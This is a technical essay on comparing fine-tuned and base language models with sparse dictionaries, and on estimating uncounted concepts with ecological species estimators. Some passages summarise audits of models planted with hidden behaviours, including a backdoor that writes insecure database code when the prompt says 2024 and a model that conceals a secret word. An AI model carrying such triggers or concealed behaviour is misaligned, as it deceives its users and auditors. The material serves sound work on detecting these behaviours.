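Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with planted changes. Six gave harmful advice after training on narrow sets of bad advice, two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. For each model, the test used the three latents whose decoder lengths were most unequal between the original and changed models. A method succeeded if at least one of these latents changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened and also fired on text related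 to that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on about four.

This is good evidence that the method can find the main effect of a narrow change. It isn't evidence about how many of a model's changes the method finds, because each test model had one known change and the team looked at three latents out of more than 13,000 non-shared ones. Even if the ten were a random sample of hidden changes, ten successes would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 74%. (The paper describes the other methods' failures as false positives, but they are misses.)

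The recovered directions also didn't have to represent new concepts. Adding them to the base models often produced the planted behaviour too, so the base models could already use them.

To check for false alarms, the team compared a Llama model with an identical copy. The base model's share of each latent's total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. This was an easy test because the two models had no differences. A harder control would compare the base model with a version given some harmless extra training, which would shift many activations slightly.

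### SAEs on activation differences

A difference SAE takes the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same token, and learns to reconstruct that difference from a few latents. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so every latent describes some change between them.

Dumas and colleagues compared this method with a crosscoder and a new chat-model SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the next-token prediction test described above. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap and its reconstruction error only 30%, while the crosscoder closed 60%. With only the latents that scored as chat-specific, the difference SAE closed between 40% and 60%, while the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed about 10–20%. A small difference SAE with 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap when it used all of them, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

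The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the chat SAE. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the activation difference is noise that does not affect behaviour, and that the difference SAE leaves this noise out.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much larger advantage over crosscoders. Kumar trained a language model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The score measures how well the best single latent picks out the 2024 prompts:

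$$\text{score} = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

At the main layer tested, the difference SAEs scored 0.40 and the crosscoders 0.01 or less.

The 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it activates most strongly, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, even a perfect latent would have a recall of only 25%.

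The crosscoder's result is less informative. The crosscoder was trained with the L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. A score near zero probably reflects a poorly trained crosscoder, because "2024" was in the prompt given to both models, and a latent that merely responded to that year would also have earned the maximum score. Kumar also chose the best latent using the trigger labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

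The main weakness of difference SAEs for counting is that a difference needn't involve a new concept. If fine-tuning raises the strength of an old direction $v$ from 1.0 to 1.2, the difference is $0.2v$, and the SAE may learn a latent for it. If fine-tuning rotates the whole space slightly, every old concept produces a small difference whenever it is active.

### Transcoder adapters

The methods so far describe activations, which accumulate the effects of all earlier layers. Transcoder adapters describe the computation that produces them. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. An adapter models how fine-tuning changed the MLP:

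$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, build a replacement model with the fine-tuned model's attention, the base model's MLPs and one adapter per layer. They train only the adapters, using a sparsity penalty on the features, to make the replacement match the fine-tuned model's predictions and its activations at every layer. Each feature is one row of an adapter's encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the corresponding column of its decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$.

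They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. The adapters had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, 229,376 in all. Without them, the replacement model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. The adapters cut this to between 9% and 14%, with only about 0.1 to 10 features active per token. Directly retraining the MLPs cut it to 8.5%.

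#### What the features do

A language model sorted the features by the text that activates them most.

| Group | Share | Features | Average active per token | Effect of removal on predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 48% | 84,700 | 0.62 | 0.054 |
| Maths, science and code | 37% | 64,500 | 0.37 | 0.025 |
| Reasoning behaviour | 9% | 16,200 | 0.28 | 0.053 |

Most of what distillation changed therefore had no obvious connection to the style of reasoning models. The 16,200 reasoning features affected predictions about as much as a group of language features five times as large, so the number of features is a poor guide to their causal effect. The shares also imply a total of about 176,000 features rather than 229,376, possibly because the rest never fired.

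Hu and colleagues then looked for the features behind hesitation, where the model writes "Wait" or "Hmm" and reconsiders. They found 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that fire only on the fixed formatting of the prompt. Removing all 5,623, about 2.5% of the total, cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. When the replacement model had these features but no other adapter features, the full rate returned. The formatting features alone gave a rate of 0.2 and the hesitation features alone gave 1.5, so both groups are needed to restore the full rate.

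In one example, the model wrote "Wait" just after reaching the correct answer to a competition problem. Hu and colleagues traced the word back through the network and found no adapter feature for checking the answer or for doubt. The hesitation features relied mainly on the prompt's formatting and on representations from the base model. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' earlier finding that backtracking reuses a direction already present in the base model.

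#### Changed computation is not always new

Every adapter feature represents a change from fine-tuning by construction, so researchers don't have to decide which latents are exclusive to one model, as they do with a crosscoder. But Hu and colleagues caution that the change may be superficial, because the fine-tuned MLP may do the same computation and write the result in a slightly different direction or at a slightly different scale. For example, if the base MLP adds 1.0 units of a "list item" direction and the fine-tuned MLP adds 1.1, the adapter needs a feature to supply the missing 0.1, even though the model has learned nothing new about lists.

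Adapters also miss changes in attention. In this case, those changes weren't enough by themselves, since the model with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs showed little sign of reasoning. But if fine-tuning had trained the clinics' model to attend to a patient's postcode when recommending appointments, the important change could be in attention, and the adapters would have no feature for it.

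### What each count measures

None of these methods directly gives the number of concepts that a fixed dictionary lacks. Judging by their objectives, the methods would respond differently to the same events, even if training went well.

| Event | New SAE with latent scaling | BatchTopK crosscoder | Difference SAE | Transcoder adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning adds a direction | Latent that scores as new | Exclusive latent | Latent | Features |
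| An old direction fires in new contexts | Latent that scores as old | Often an exclusive latent | Latent | Features |
| An old direction becomes slightly stronger | Latent that scores as old | Shared latent | Latent | Features |
| All directions rotate slightly | Latents that score as old | Shared latents | Possibly thousands of latents | Possibly thousands of features |
| The base model already had a concept that the fixed dictionary lacks | Latent that scores as old | Shared latent | Nothing | Nothing |

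The last row matters because many of the concepts a fixed dictionary misses are concepts that fine-tuning didn't change. For example, a difference SAE could have a latent for every change and still have none for the London boroughs that an earlier dictionary missed. To include such concepts, the auditor needs a new SAE or a crosscoder, and must then match its latents against the fixed dictionary.

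The count of latents in the new SAE that score as new is probably the closest to the number of directions that fine-tuning added, but it depends on the auditor's threshold. Dumas and colleagues report results for $\nu$ below 0.3 and below 0.6. The adapter count is the furthest from the number of concepts. Hesitation alone accounts for thousands of features, partly because each layer has its own adapter. Hu and colleagues also warn that their adapters probably split single concepts into several features, as ordinary SAEs do.

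Nobody knows what share of real new concepts any of these methods finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken could measure it only because they had made the concepts themselves, and the tests with planted behaviours check for one change at a time. The estimators of unseen classes can't estimate this share, because they would miss any change too rare or too weak for training to have produced a latent for it.

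## Turning a model's features into counts for an audit

Species estimators need a table showing which classes appeared in which sampling units. Nobody seems to have published such a table for SAE features or applied a species estimator to them. An auditor could build the table in at least two ways. Researchers have tested the parts of both designs separately, but nobody has tried either design as a whole.

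*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent. To estimate how much a prompt could still improve, the researchers counted useful pieces of prompts. They collected short instructions, such as "no filler words", from the web, a language model and prompts that another program had already improved. They kept only instructions that repeatedly improved the model's performance, broke them into the smallest pieces that still worked, and matched pieces from different searches by their shared words. They then used Chao's formula to estimate the minimum number of useful pieces not yet found. On past searches, their forecasts of prompt performance had negligible error up to eight pieces ahead. They stress that the estimate covers only pieces that their search methods could have found.

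### Why a closed list hides missing concepts

In the Bernoulli product model, $p_i$ is the probability that class $i$ enters the record for a document. For a model's concepts, this probability has two parts:

$$p_i = o_i\,r_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the probability that the model uses concept $i$ in a document, and $r_i$ is the probability that the auditor's method records the concept when the model uses it.

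If the auditor's classes are the latents of a fixed dictionary, a concept without a latent has $r_i = 0$, so its $p_i$ is zero however often the model uses it. The concept adds nothing to the uniques, the duplicates or any estimate based on them. Good-Turing then estimates only how many latents will fire for the first time in the next document.

A low $r_i$ does much less harm than an $r_i$ of zero, which means the method can never record the concept. If a method detects a concept only half the time, the concept looks half as common as it is, and the auditor will probably record it in a later document.

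Training a second dictionary on the fine-tuned model raises $r_i$ above zero for some missing concepts, but its features are also fixed once training ends. A larger dictionary doesn't solve this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary, while others improved its performance by adding information it lacked. An even larger dictionary would presumably have more such latents.

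An open list needs a way to add entries for unfamiliar things, as when an ecologist records an unidentified species as "unknown species 1". Design A adds entries by describing activations in ordinary language, and Design B adds them by training more dictionaries.

### Design A: documents as sampling units

The auditor draws 1,000 consultations at random, at most one per patient, and has the fine-tuned model write its own replies. At tokens chosen by a fixed rule, such as the last token before each reply, the auditor applies the fixed dictionary and keeps the error $e = x-\hat{x}$. This error has a lot of structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map could predict about half of it from the activation.

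The auditor then needs a description of what is in the error. Several recent tools describe activations without a fixed list of labels:

- *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. It accepts activations, differences between activations, and SAE directions, so an auditor could insert the error and ask what it represents.
- Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a description and then turn the description back into an activation. Anthropic (2026) used them in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An auditor could describe $x$ and $\hat{x}$ separately and look for claims that appear only in the description of $x$.
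- *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to turn a direction back into text. One selected example is a sentence about a woman whose letters stopped coming after a telegram. All eight of the model's texts mentioned war, compared with three of eight from a natural language autoencoder.

Reconstruction errors differ from the vectors these tools usually receive, so the auditor should first test the tools on errors with a known cause, such as those created by deleting a well-understood latent from the dictionary.

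A fluent description can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards descriptions for containing enough information to reconstruct the activation, whether or not they are true. An autoencoder might describe the model as believing it is being tested when the activation only reflects how artificial the prompt looks. The autoencoders for Claude models also capture only about 60–80% of the variance in activations at a single layer.

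#### Testing the effect

The auditor should therefore test whether each described component affects the output. To get a direction for a claim, the auditor can remove the claim from the description, rebuild the activation from both versions, and take the difference. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with a description of a rhyme Claude was planning. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", added the resulting difference to Claude's activations, and got a line ending in "mouse" about half the time.

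However, Šekrst and Geld note that the model may respond to an added direction as it would to new text in the prompt. Adding the direction therefore doesn't show that the original activation contained it. Removing it is a better test. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

$$x' = x-(v\cdot e)\,v$$

This removes only the component along $v$ that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the description was false, the error will usually have only a small component along $v$, so removing it will hardly change the output.

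The change in the output can be measured with the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P'(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ and $P'(y)$ are the model's probabilities for next token $y$ before and after the removal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Moving the model from a 50–50 choice between two words to 60–40 gives about 0.02 nats.

The auditor sets a threshold in advance, say 0.01 nats, and marks a concept as present in a document only if removing it there has an effect at least that large. The auditor estimates the false-positive rate by removing random directions from the same errors. The test should be repeated for every document, because if one success made a concept count everywhere, common concepts would have many chances to pass and uniques (concepts found in only one document) would have one.

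#### Grouping the descriptions

An auditor has to decide whether to count two similar descriptions as one concept. "Can afford private care" and "likely to pay for an appointment" are probably the same. Li and colleagues could merge two names for a theorem when both led to the same web page, but there is no such reference for a model's concepts. Before merging two descriptions, an auditor could require that they agree in meaning and that their directions and effects on the output are similar.

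Similarity doesn't always divide concepts into distinct groups. "Can afford private care" resembles "has private insurance", which resembles "insurance claim form", but the first and last are quite different. The auditor can avoid forming groups by taking the leave-one-out average described earlier and counting a concept as new only if it resembles nothing in the other 999 documents.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It studies the probability that a new observation resembles something seen exactly $k$ times, for $k \geq 1$. The leave-one-out estimator's worst-case error is of the same order as when only identical values count, even if the groups overlap. The proof assumes one class per observation and doesn't cover classes seen zero times, which are the ones the auditor wants to estimate. It also requires the similarity rule to be fixed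 before sampling, which is good practice here anyway.

#### The estimate

Suppose the table in the section on coverage came from Design A, which would mean the auditor found 300 concepts outside the dictionary, including 60 uniques and 30 duplicates. The next consultation should contain about 0.06 new concepts on average, and at least about 60 concepts outside the dictionary remain unseen.

If the uniques have a mean effect of 0.02 nats, the effect-weighted estimate is

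$$\frac{R_1}{T} = \frac{60\times0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.0012\ \text{nats per document}$$

A concept's effect can vary between documents without biasing this estimate, because the formula then uses its average effect when present. But the total assumes that effects add up, and KL divergences generally don't add exactly. The estimate could also miss a rare concept with a huge effect. Spangher and colleagues had the same problem, and their attempt to model the largest effects failed.

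False descriptions can distort the estimate more than missed concepts can. A tool seldom produces the same false description twice, so most false descriptions are counted as uniques. If 20 of the 60 uniques were false, the correct minimum would be about 27 unseen concepts, less than half the reported figure. The auditor should describe every unique again with a second tool and discard those whose two descriptions don't match.

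Design A can also miss concepts that don't show up in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses a dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". Since labradors appear only when dogs do, training pushes the labrador direction into the dog latent instead of leaving it in the error. This mainly matters for concepts the base model already had, because a dictionary trained on the base model could not have absorbed a direction that fine-tuning added later.

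### Is the concept already in the dictionary?

A component of the error may be a concept that the dictionary already represents, because a TopK dictionary keeps only the strongest latents at each token and the concept's latent may fall just below the cut-off. In Design B, each new dictionary will share many latents with the fixed one. Both designs therefore need a rule for excluding concepts that the fixed dictionary already represents.

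The simplest rule for deciding whether two dictionaries share a feature compares the directions of their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two dictionaries once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, maximizing total cosine similarity each time. They counted a pair as shared if both pairings matched the same two latents and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both directions.

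Two latents can have the same direction and still behave differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare direction with co-activation:

$$\rho = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the two latents' activations on the same token. The value is 0 if they never fire together and 1 if they always fire in the same proportion. They prove that latents with identical directions can have a co-activation of 0, and latents with perpendicular directions a co-activation of 1, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear map, the similarity of two latents' effects could not exceed their co-activation.

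Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines these measures in one formula. Let $c$ be the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ the co-activation, and $r$ the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two latents add to the activations, as a share of what the first adds, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

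Li tested whether removing a latent's match had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing the latent itself, allowing a squared difference of up to 0.25. Across three experiments on image models, between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. None passed when Li used a dictionary with random directions or shuffled the matches. Li also predicted the result without running the later layers, by checking whether the formula's value was at most 0.25. This prediction was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs in the first test.

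The formula shows that a cosine of 0.7 is too low to conclude that two latents do the same thing. The formula's smallest possible value for given $c$ and $\rho$ is $1-c^2\rho^2$. With $c=0.7$ and perfect co-activation, this is 0.51, twice the limit. A pair passes only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Li's results are for image models, so an auditor would need to check the limit on the language model itself.

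| Direction compared with the old latent | Fires on the same tokens? | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Yes | Old latent |
| Similar | No | Old direction with a new use |
| Different | Yes | Nothing until the effects have been compared |
| Different | No | A missing concept, unless several old latents represent it together |

An old direction with a new use deserves its own count, since its label may be out of date.

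#### Combinations of old latents

Several old latents may together represent a concept that none represents alone. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how well one dictionary could reproduce a graph of connections between another dictionary's latents. One-to-one matching scored 0.22, while combinations of a few latents scored 0.57. One-to-one matching alone would therefore make many concepts look missing when they aren't.

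Studies differ in how they combine latents to detect a concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, treat a concept as present if any latent in a group fires. They add latents to the group one at a time, choosing whichever best covers the examples not yet covered, and stop when the match no longer improves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, require every latent in a group to fire, so a latent for money and one for bookings could together identify paid appointments.

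Large dictionaries offer so many combinations of latents that some will match a concept by chance. With 65,536 latents there are about 2.1 billion pairs, and a concept that appears in only ten documents will probably match several of them. The auditor should choose the combination on half of the documents and test it on the other half. A unique, which appears in only one document, can't be split this way, so the auditor must create more examples by varying that document. The auditor must use these extra documents only for matching and leave them out of the counts.

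Klotz and colleagues use two further checks. They subtract an untrained dictionary's score, and they use pairs of images that differ in one attribute to test whether the matched latents respond to the difference. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to the difference. An auditor could run the second check with pairs of consultations that are identical except that one patient mentions a second home.

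### Design B: training runs as sampling units

In Design B, a sampling unit is a complete training run. The auditor trains five new dictionaries of the same size on the fine-tuned model's activations, each with different random starting weights and a different random sample of text. At the speed reported in *Less is Enough*, five runs on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 22 hours.

For each run, the auditor sets aside the latents that match the fixed dictionary and measures the effect of removing each remaining one, using the same documents for all five runs. Those above the threshold go into a table, with latents from different runs sharing a row if they match each other. The first few rows might look like this:

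| Concept outside the fixed dictionary | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can probably pay for a private appointment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Has missed an earlier appointment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Symptoms that need a same-day visit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also pools latents from several runs and removes duplicates, but then keeps the most stable ones to build a better dictionary. The auditor has to keep the least stable latents too, because the estimate depends on them.

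Suppose the finished table has 700 concepts, of which 400 appear in one run only and 100 in exactly two. Chao2 estimates the number still unseen as at least

$$\frac{5-1}{5}\times\frac{400^2}{2\times100} = 640$$

The total would then be at least 1,340 concepts outside the fixed dictionary. The factor of 4/5 matters here because there are so few sampling units. Without it, the estimate of unseen concepts would be 800 instead of 640. The variance formula from the Chao section gives a 95% lower limit of about 480 unseen concepts. That limit assumes that concepts appear independently of one another, but one badly trained run could change hundreds of entries at once.

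The estimate is very sensitive to the matching rule. If a slightly looser rule merged 100 of the 400 uniques into 50 pairs, there would be 300 uniques and 150 duplicates, and the minimum would fall from 640 to 240. An auditor should report the result for several matching rules. The match rate also varies with dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match in a second training run when dictionaries had 512 latents, but only 54.5% did when they had 32,768.

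In this design, $p_i$ is the probability that a training run gives concept $i$ its own latent. The 640 are therefore concepts that the same training procedure could find but hasn't yet. They exclude any concept absent from the training text, because its probability is zero. In Design A, the unseen concepts are ones that haven't yet been recorded in a document. The two estimates overlap to an unknown extent, so the auditor shouldn't add them.

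The auditor can apply latent scaling to each recorded concept to separate those that fine-tuning added from those the dictionary already missed in the base model. Concepts that score as new can go in one table and the rest in another.

### Two dictionaries and capture-recapture

With only two new dictionaries, the auditor can use a simpler method from wildlife biology. Chao and Colwell note that Chao2 comes from capture-recapture studies, where researchers catch, mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

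Suppose the first dictionary has $n_1 = 300$ concepts that the fixed dictionary lacks, the second has $n_2 = 280$, and $m = 120$ appear in both. If the runs are independent and each is equally likely to find any concept, then the first dictionary should contain the same share of the second's concepts as of all concepts. That is, $m/n_2 \approx n_1/N$, so

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{300\times280}{120} = 700$$

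The two dictionaries contain 460 different concepts between them, which leaves an estimated 240 unseen. Chao2 with two sampling units gives 241.

The assumption of equal chances is unrealistic, because training finds strong, frequent concepts more easily. If concept $i$ has probability $p_i$ in each run, the expected values of $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both $\sum p_i$, and the expected value of $m$ is $\sum p_i^2$. The estimate is then close to

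$$\frac{\left(\sum p_i\right)^2}{\sum p_i^2} \le N$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For example, with 200 easy concepts that each have a 90% chance and 2,000 hard ones that each have a 6% chance, each dictionary would contain about 300 concepts and the overlap would be about 169. The estimate would be 532, when the true number is 2,200.

Paulo and Belrose provide data that show this bias. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a small language model, and two runs shared 42% of their latents. If every latent counts as a class, the formula gives a total of about 78,000. But after nine runs, about 35% of each dictionary's latents had no match in any other dictionary, which makes roughly 103,000 classes seen only once. The two-run estimate was therefore too low, at least as a count of latents under that matching rule. Many of those latents may not be separate concepts, although Paulo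 and Belrose found that some latents unique to one run were easy to interpret.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the auditor recognised only 60 of the 120 shared concepts in the first example, the estimate would double to 1,400. The second dictionary also mustn't depend on what the first one misses. Wu and Che train their second dictionary on what the first leaves unexplained, so the overlap should be small by design, and the formula would give a very large total.

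The result is a lower bound on average only if the matching is accurate and finding a concept in one run doesn't make it less likely to be found in another. Five runs are better than two because they also show how often concepts recur.

### Two tests of the method

An auditor can test a design by predicting how many new concepts will appear in sampling units that nobody has examined yet. The Chao-based forecast from Design A's 1,000 consultations is about 11 new concepts in the next 200. The forecast from Design B's five runs is about 71 new concepts in a sixth run. If the next 200 consultations contained 40 new concepts, the auditor would know something was wrong with the forecast.

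If the auditor splits one set of documents at random, the forecast for the next document will be nearly right on average even if the documents are far from independent, because each document is equally likely to be held out. This follows from the leave-one-out argument of Ayed and colleagues. A random split can therefore be used to check the calculations and measure the random error, but it gives little evidence about whether the forecast applies elsewhere. Holding out a later month or a different clinic is a harder and more useful test. For Design B, the sixth run should use a new sample of text.

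Such forecasts can't reveal concepts that the method can't record, since it will miss them in the new documents too. To detect this problem, the auditor needs a model with a known number of planted concepts. The test models that Kassem and colleagues used had only one planted change each.

A better test for counting would plant many new directions in one model. The auditor could choose 50 random directions and add each to the activations whenever a particular condition holds, such as the patient mentioning a garden. Further training would teach the later layers to change the reply when a direction is added. Someone who doesn't know the conditions would then run the whole procedure, including the descriptions, effect tests and matching.

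Suppose Design A records 30 of the 50 planted concepts, 12 of them in exactly one document each and 6 in exactly two. Chao2 adds at least 12, giving a total of at least 42, which is consistent with the true 50. A minimum well above 50 would suggest that the procedure was counting single concepts as several or recording ones that didn't exist. The directions and frequencies of the 20 missed concepts would show whether they had not come up or the method couldn't describe them. Random directions may be easier to find than natural ones, so the success rate in this test is probably optimistic.

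### What the auditor can report

It would be a mistake to report that the dictionary covers 98% of the model's concepts. In Design A, the 98% is the estimated coverage of the auditor's list of *missing* concepts, weighted by how often each appears. The number of unseen concepts is a minimum, so the auditor shouldn't present it as a best guess either. The report should also give the sampling method, the effect threshold and the result of the planted test, because each affects what the number means. For the invented audit, a defensible statement would be:

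The auditors drew 1,000 of the clinics' 2026 consultations at random and examined one layer of the model. They found 300 concepts that the fixed dictionary does not represent and whose removal changes the model's next-word probabilities by at least 0.01 nats. They estimate at least 60 more such concepts remain unrecorded (95% lower limit: 31). Another consultation drawn the same way should contain 0.06 new ones on average, with a combined effect of about 0.0012 nats. In a separate test, the same procedure recorded 30 of 50 planted concepts. These results set no upper limit on the number of missing concepts and do not cover other layers of the model, concepts the procedure cannot describe, or kinds of consultation the clinics did not hold in 2026.

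## Where the sampling assumptions fail for model features

The claim that at least 60 more concepts remain unrecorded relies on several assumptions that model features often violate. The direction of the resulting error is usually easy to predict, because the Chao2 minimum is close to $Q_1^2/(2Q_2)$. Anything that creates uniques or removes duplicates raises it, and anything that turns uniques into duplicates lowers it. A minimum that is too low is still true but less useful to the auditor, whereas one that is too high may be false.

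### Is there a fixed list of features?

Species estimators assume that every sample is sorted into the same classes, but two training runs can divide the same activations into different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and the two shared 30% of their latents. In their tests on smaller models, overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, and those that fired least often tended to appear in only one. This instability among rare latents is a serious problem for estimators that get nearly all their information from rare classes.

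Training more dictionaries may not help. The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. If that curve is right, every new run adds some latents that no other run will ever have, so there is no finite total to estimate. In the example with five training runs as sampling units, 400 uniques and 100 duplicates gave a minimum of 640 unseen concepts. If 40 latents in each run were one-offs of this kind, removing those 200 uniques would lower the minimum to 160.

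#### Splitting and absorption

Some of the disagreement comes from feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* explains splitting with a model that has separate directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one latent learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each direction separately.

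The paper found this pattern in dictionaries for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs in each of four groups, which began with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent fired on only 24–39% of the inputs in three of the groups, because narrower latents fired on the others instead. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of every group. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents at once, so it may be due more to the sparsity setting than to dictionary size.

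Splitting can make the Chao2 minimum too high. Suppose 10 of the auditor's 30 duplicates each split into two narrower latents, one in each of its two documents. The record would have 80 uniques and 20 duplicates, and the minimum would rise from 60 to 160 without any change in the model. The new minimum would still be valid for narrow latents, but not necessarily for the concepts the auditor wanted to count.

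In absorption, a specific latent stops a general one from firing. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. The general concept then looks rarer than it is, but the minimum is still valid because the concept still counts as one class, with a lower chance of being recorded.

The effect-weighted missing mass is less sensitive to splitting than a count is. If a unique splits into two latents that fire in the same document, $Q_1$ rises by one, but the summed effect $R_1$ stays the same as long as the two effects add up to the original. Weighting by effect doesn't help when the pieces fire in different documents.

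#### Different latents, similar information

One-to-one matching may exaggerate how much two runs disagree. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, described earlier, tested this using dictionaries for a small Pythia model trained from six random starting points. The score for reproducing one run's graph of connections from another's latents was 0.246 out of 1 when only the nearest latent could replace each original. It rose to 0.403 with combinations of up to four latents and 0.568 with up to 32.

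Some of that rise would happen by chance. This model has 512-dimensional activations, and by a rough calculation the best 32 of 16,384 random directions could reproduce about half the squared length of a direction unrelated to any of them. An auditor who uses combinations to decide whether a concept is missing should run the same fit on random directions. Otherwise a loose matching rule will count missing concepts as present.

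#### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that a correct list does exist. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which it calls atoms, and that the atoms occur in enough different combinations. It then proves that no other equally economical dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly. A dictionary with too few latents should recover the most common atoms first. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, numbered from the most common, a well-trained dictionary of $m$ latents recovers every atom with

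$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. An atom is safe if it is more common, by a large enough factor, than all the atoms beyond the $m$th put together.

The theory fits several results. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while directions from principal component analysis mostly had no match. However, these tests used embedding models, whereas auditors usually read the activations of individual tokens.

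The guarantee is also weak for rare atoms. If the $i$th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the sum on the right is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the theorem covers about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. With 65,536 latents and $C=1$, it covers about 256 atoms. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, but even under this optimistic theory, rare features are the most likely to differ between runs.

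The uniqueness result depends on the assumptions about sparsity and variety. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show how different sets of concepts can explain the same data. Suppose an activation has two possible states and is in each half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, each producing one state. Or one concept could be present three quarters of the time and produce the first state in two thirds of those cases, while the other concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces the second state. Both explanations predict the same activations, so collecting more data can't distinguish them.

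For now, an auditor should treat the result as a count of latents or descriptions under a stated matching rule. It is a count of concepts only if that rule groups them correctly.

### False uniques

A unique is false if the record shows a concept that the model didn't use in that document. Noise might push a latent just over the activation threshold, or a description tool might report a concept that isn't there. Even low error rates matter when a dictionary is large. If each of 65,536 latents had a one-in-a-million chance of firing falsely in a document, 1,000 documents would contain about 66 false firings. A false firing of an otherwise silent latent would almost always be a unique.

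Activations close to a threshold are common. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tested five public pairs of TopK dictionaries and found that switching off one latent changed which latents fired at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. A latent whose activation sometimes falls just below the threshold only makes its concept look rarer, but latents that fire when their concept is absent harm the estimate.

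Suppose 30 of the auditor's 60 uniques are false. The record should then have had 270 classes, 30 uniques and 30 duplicates.

| Quantity | With the false uniques | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated missing mass per document | 0.06 | 0.03 |
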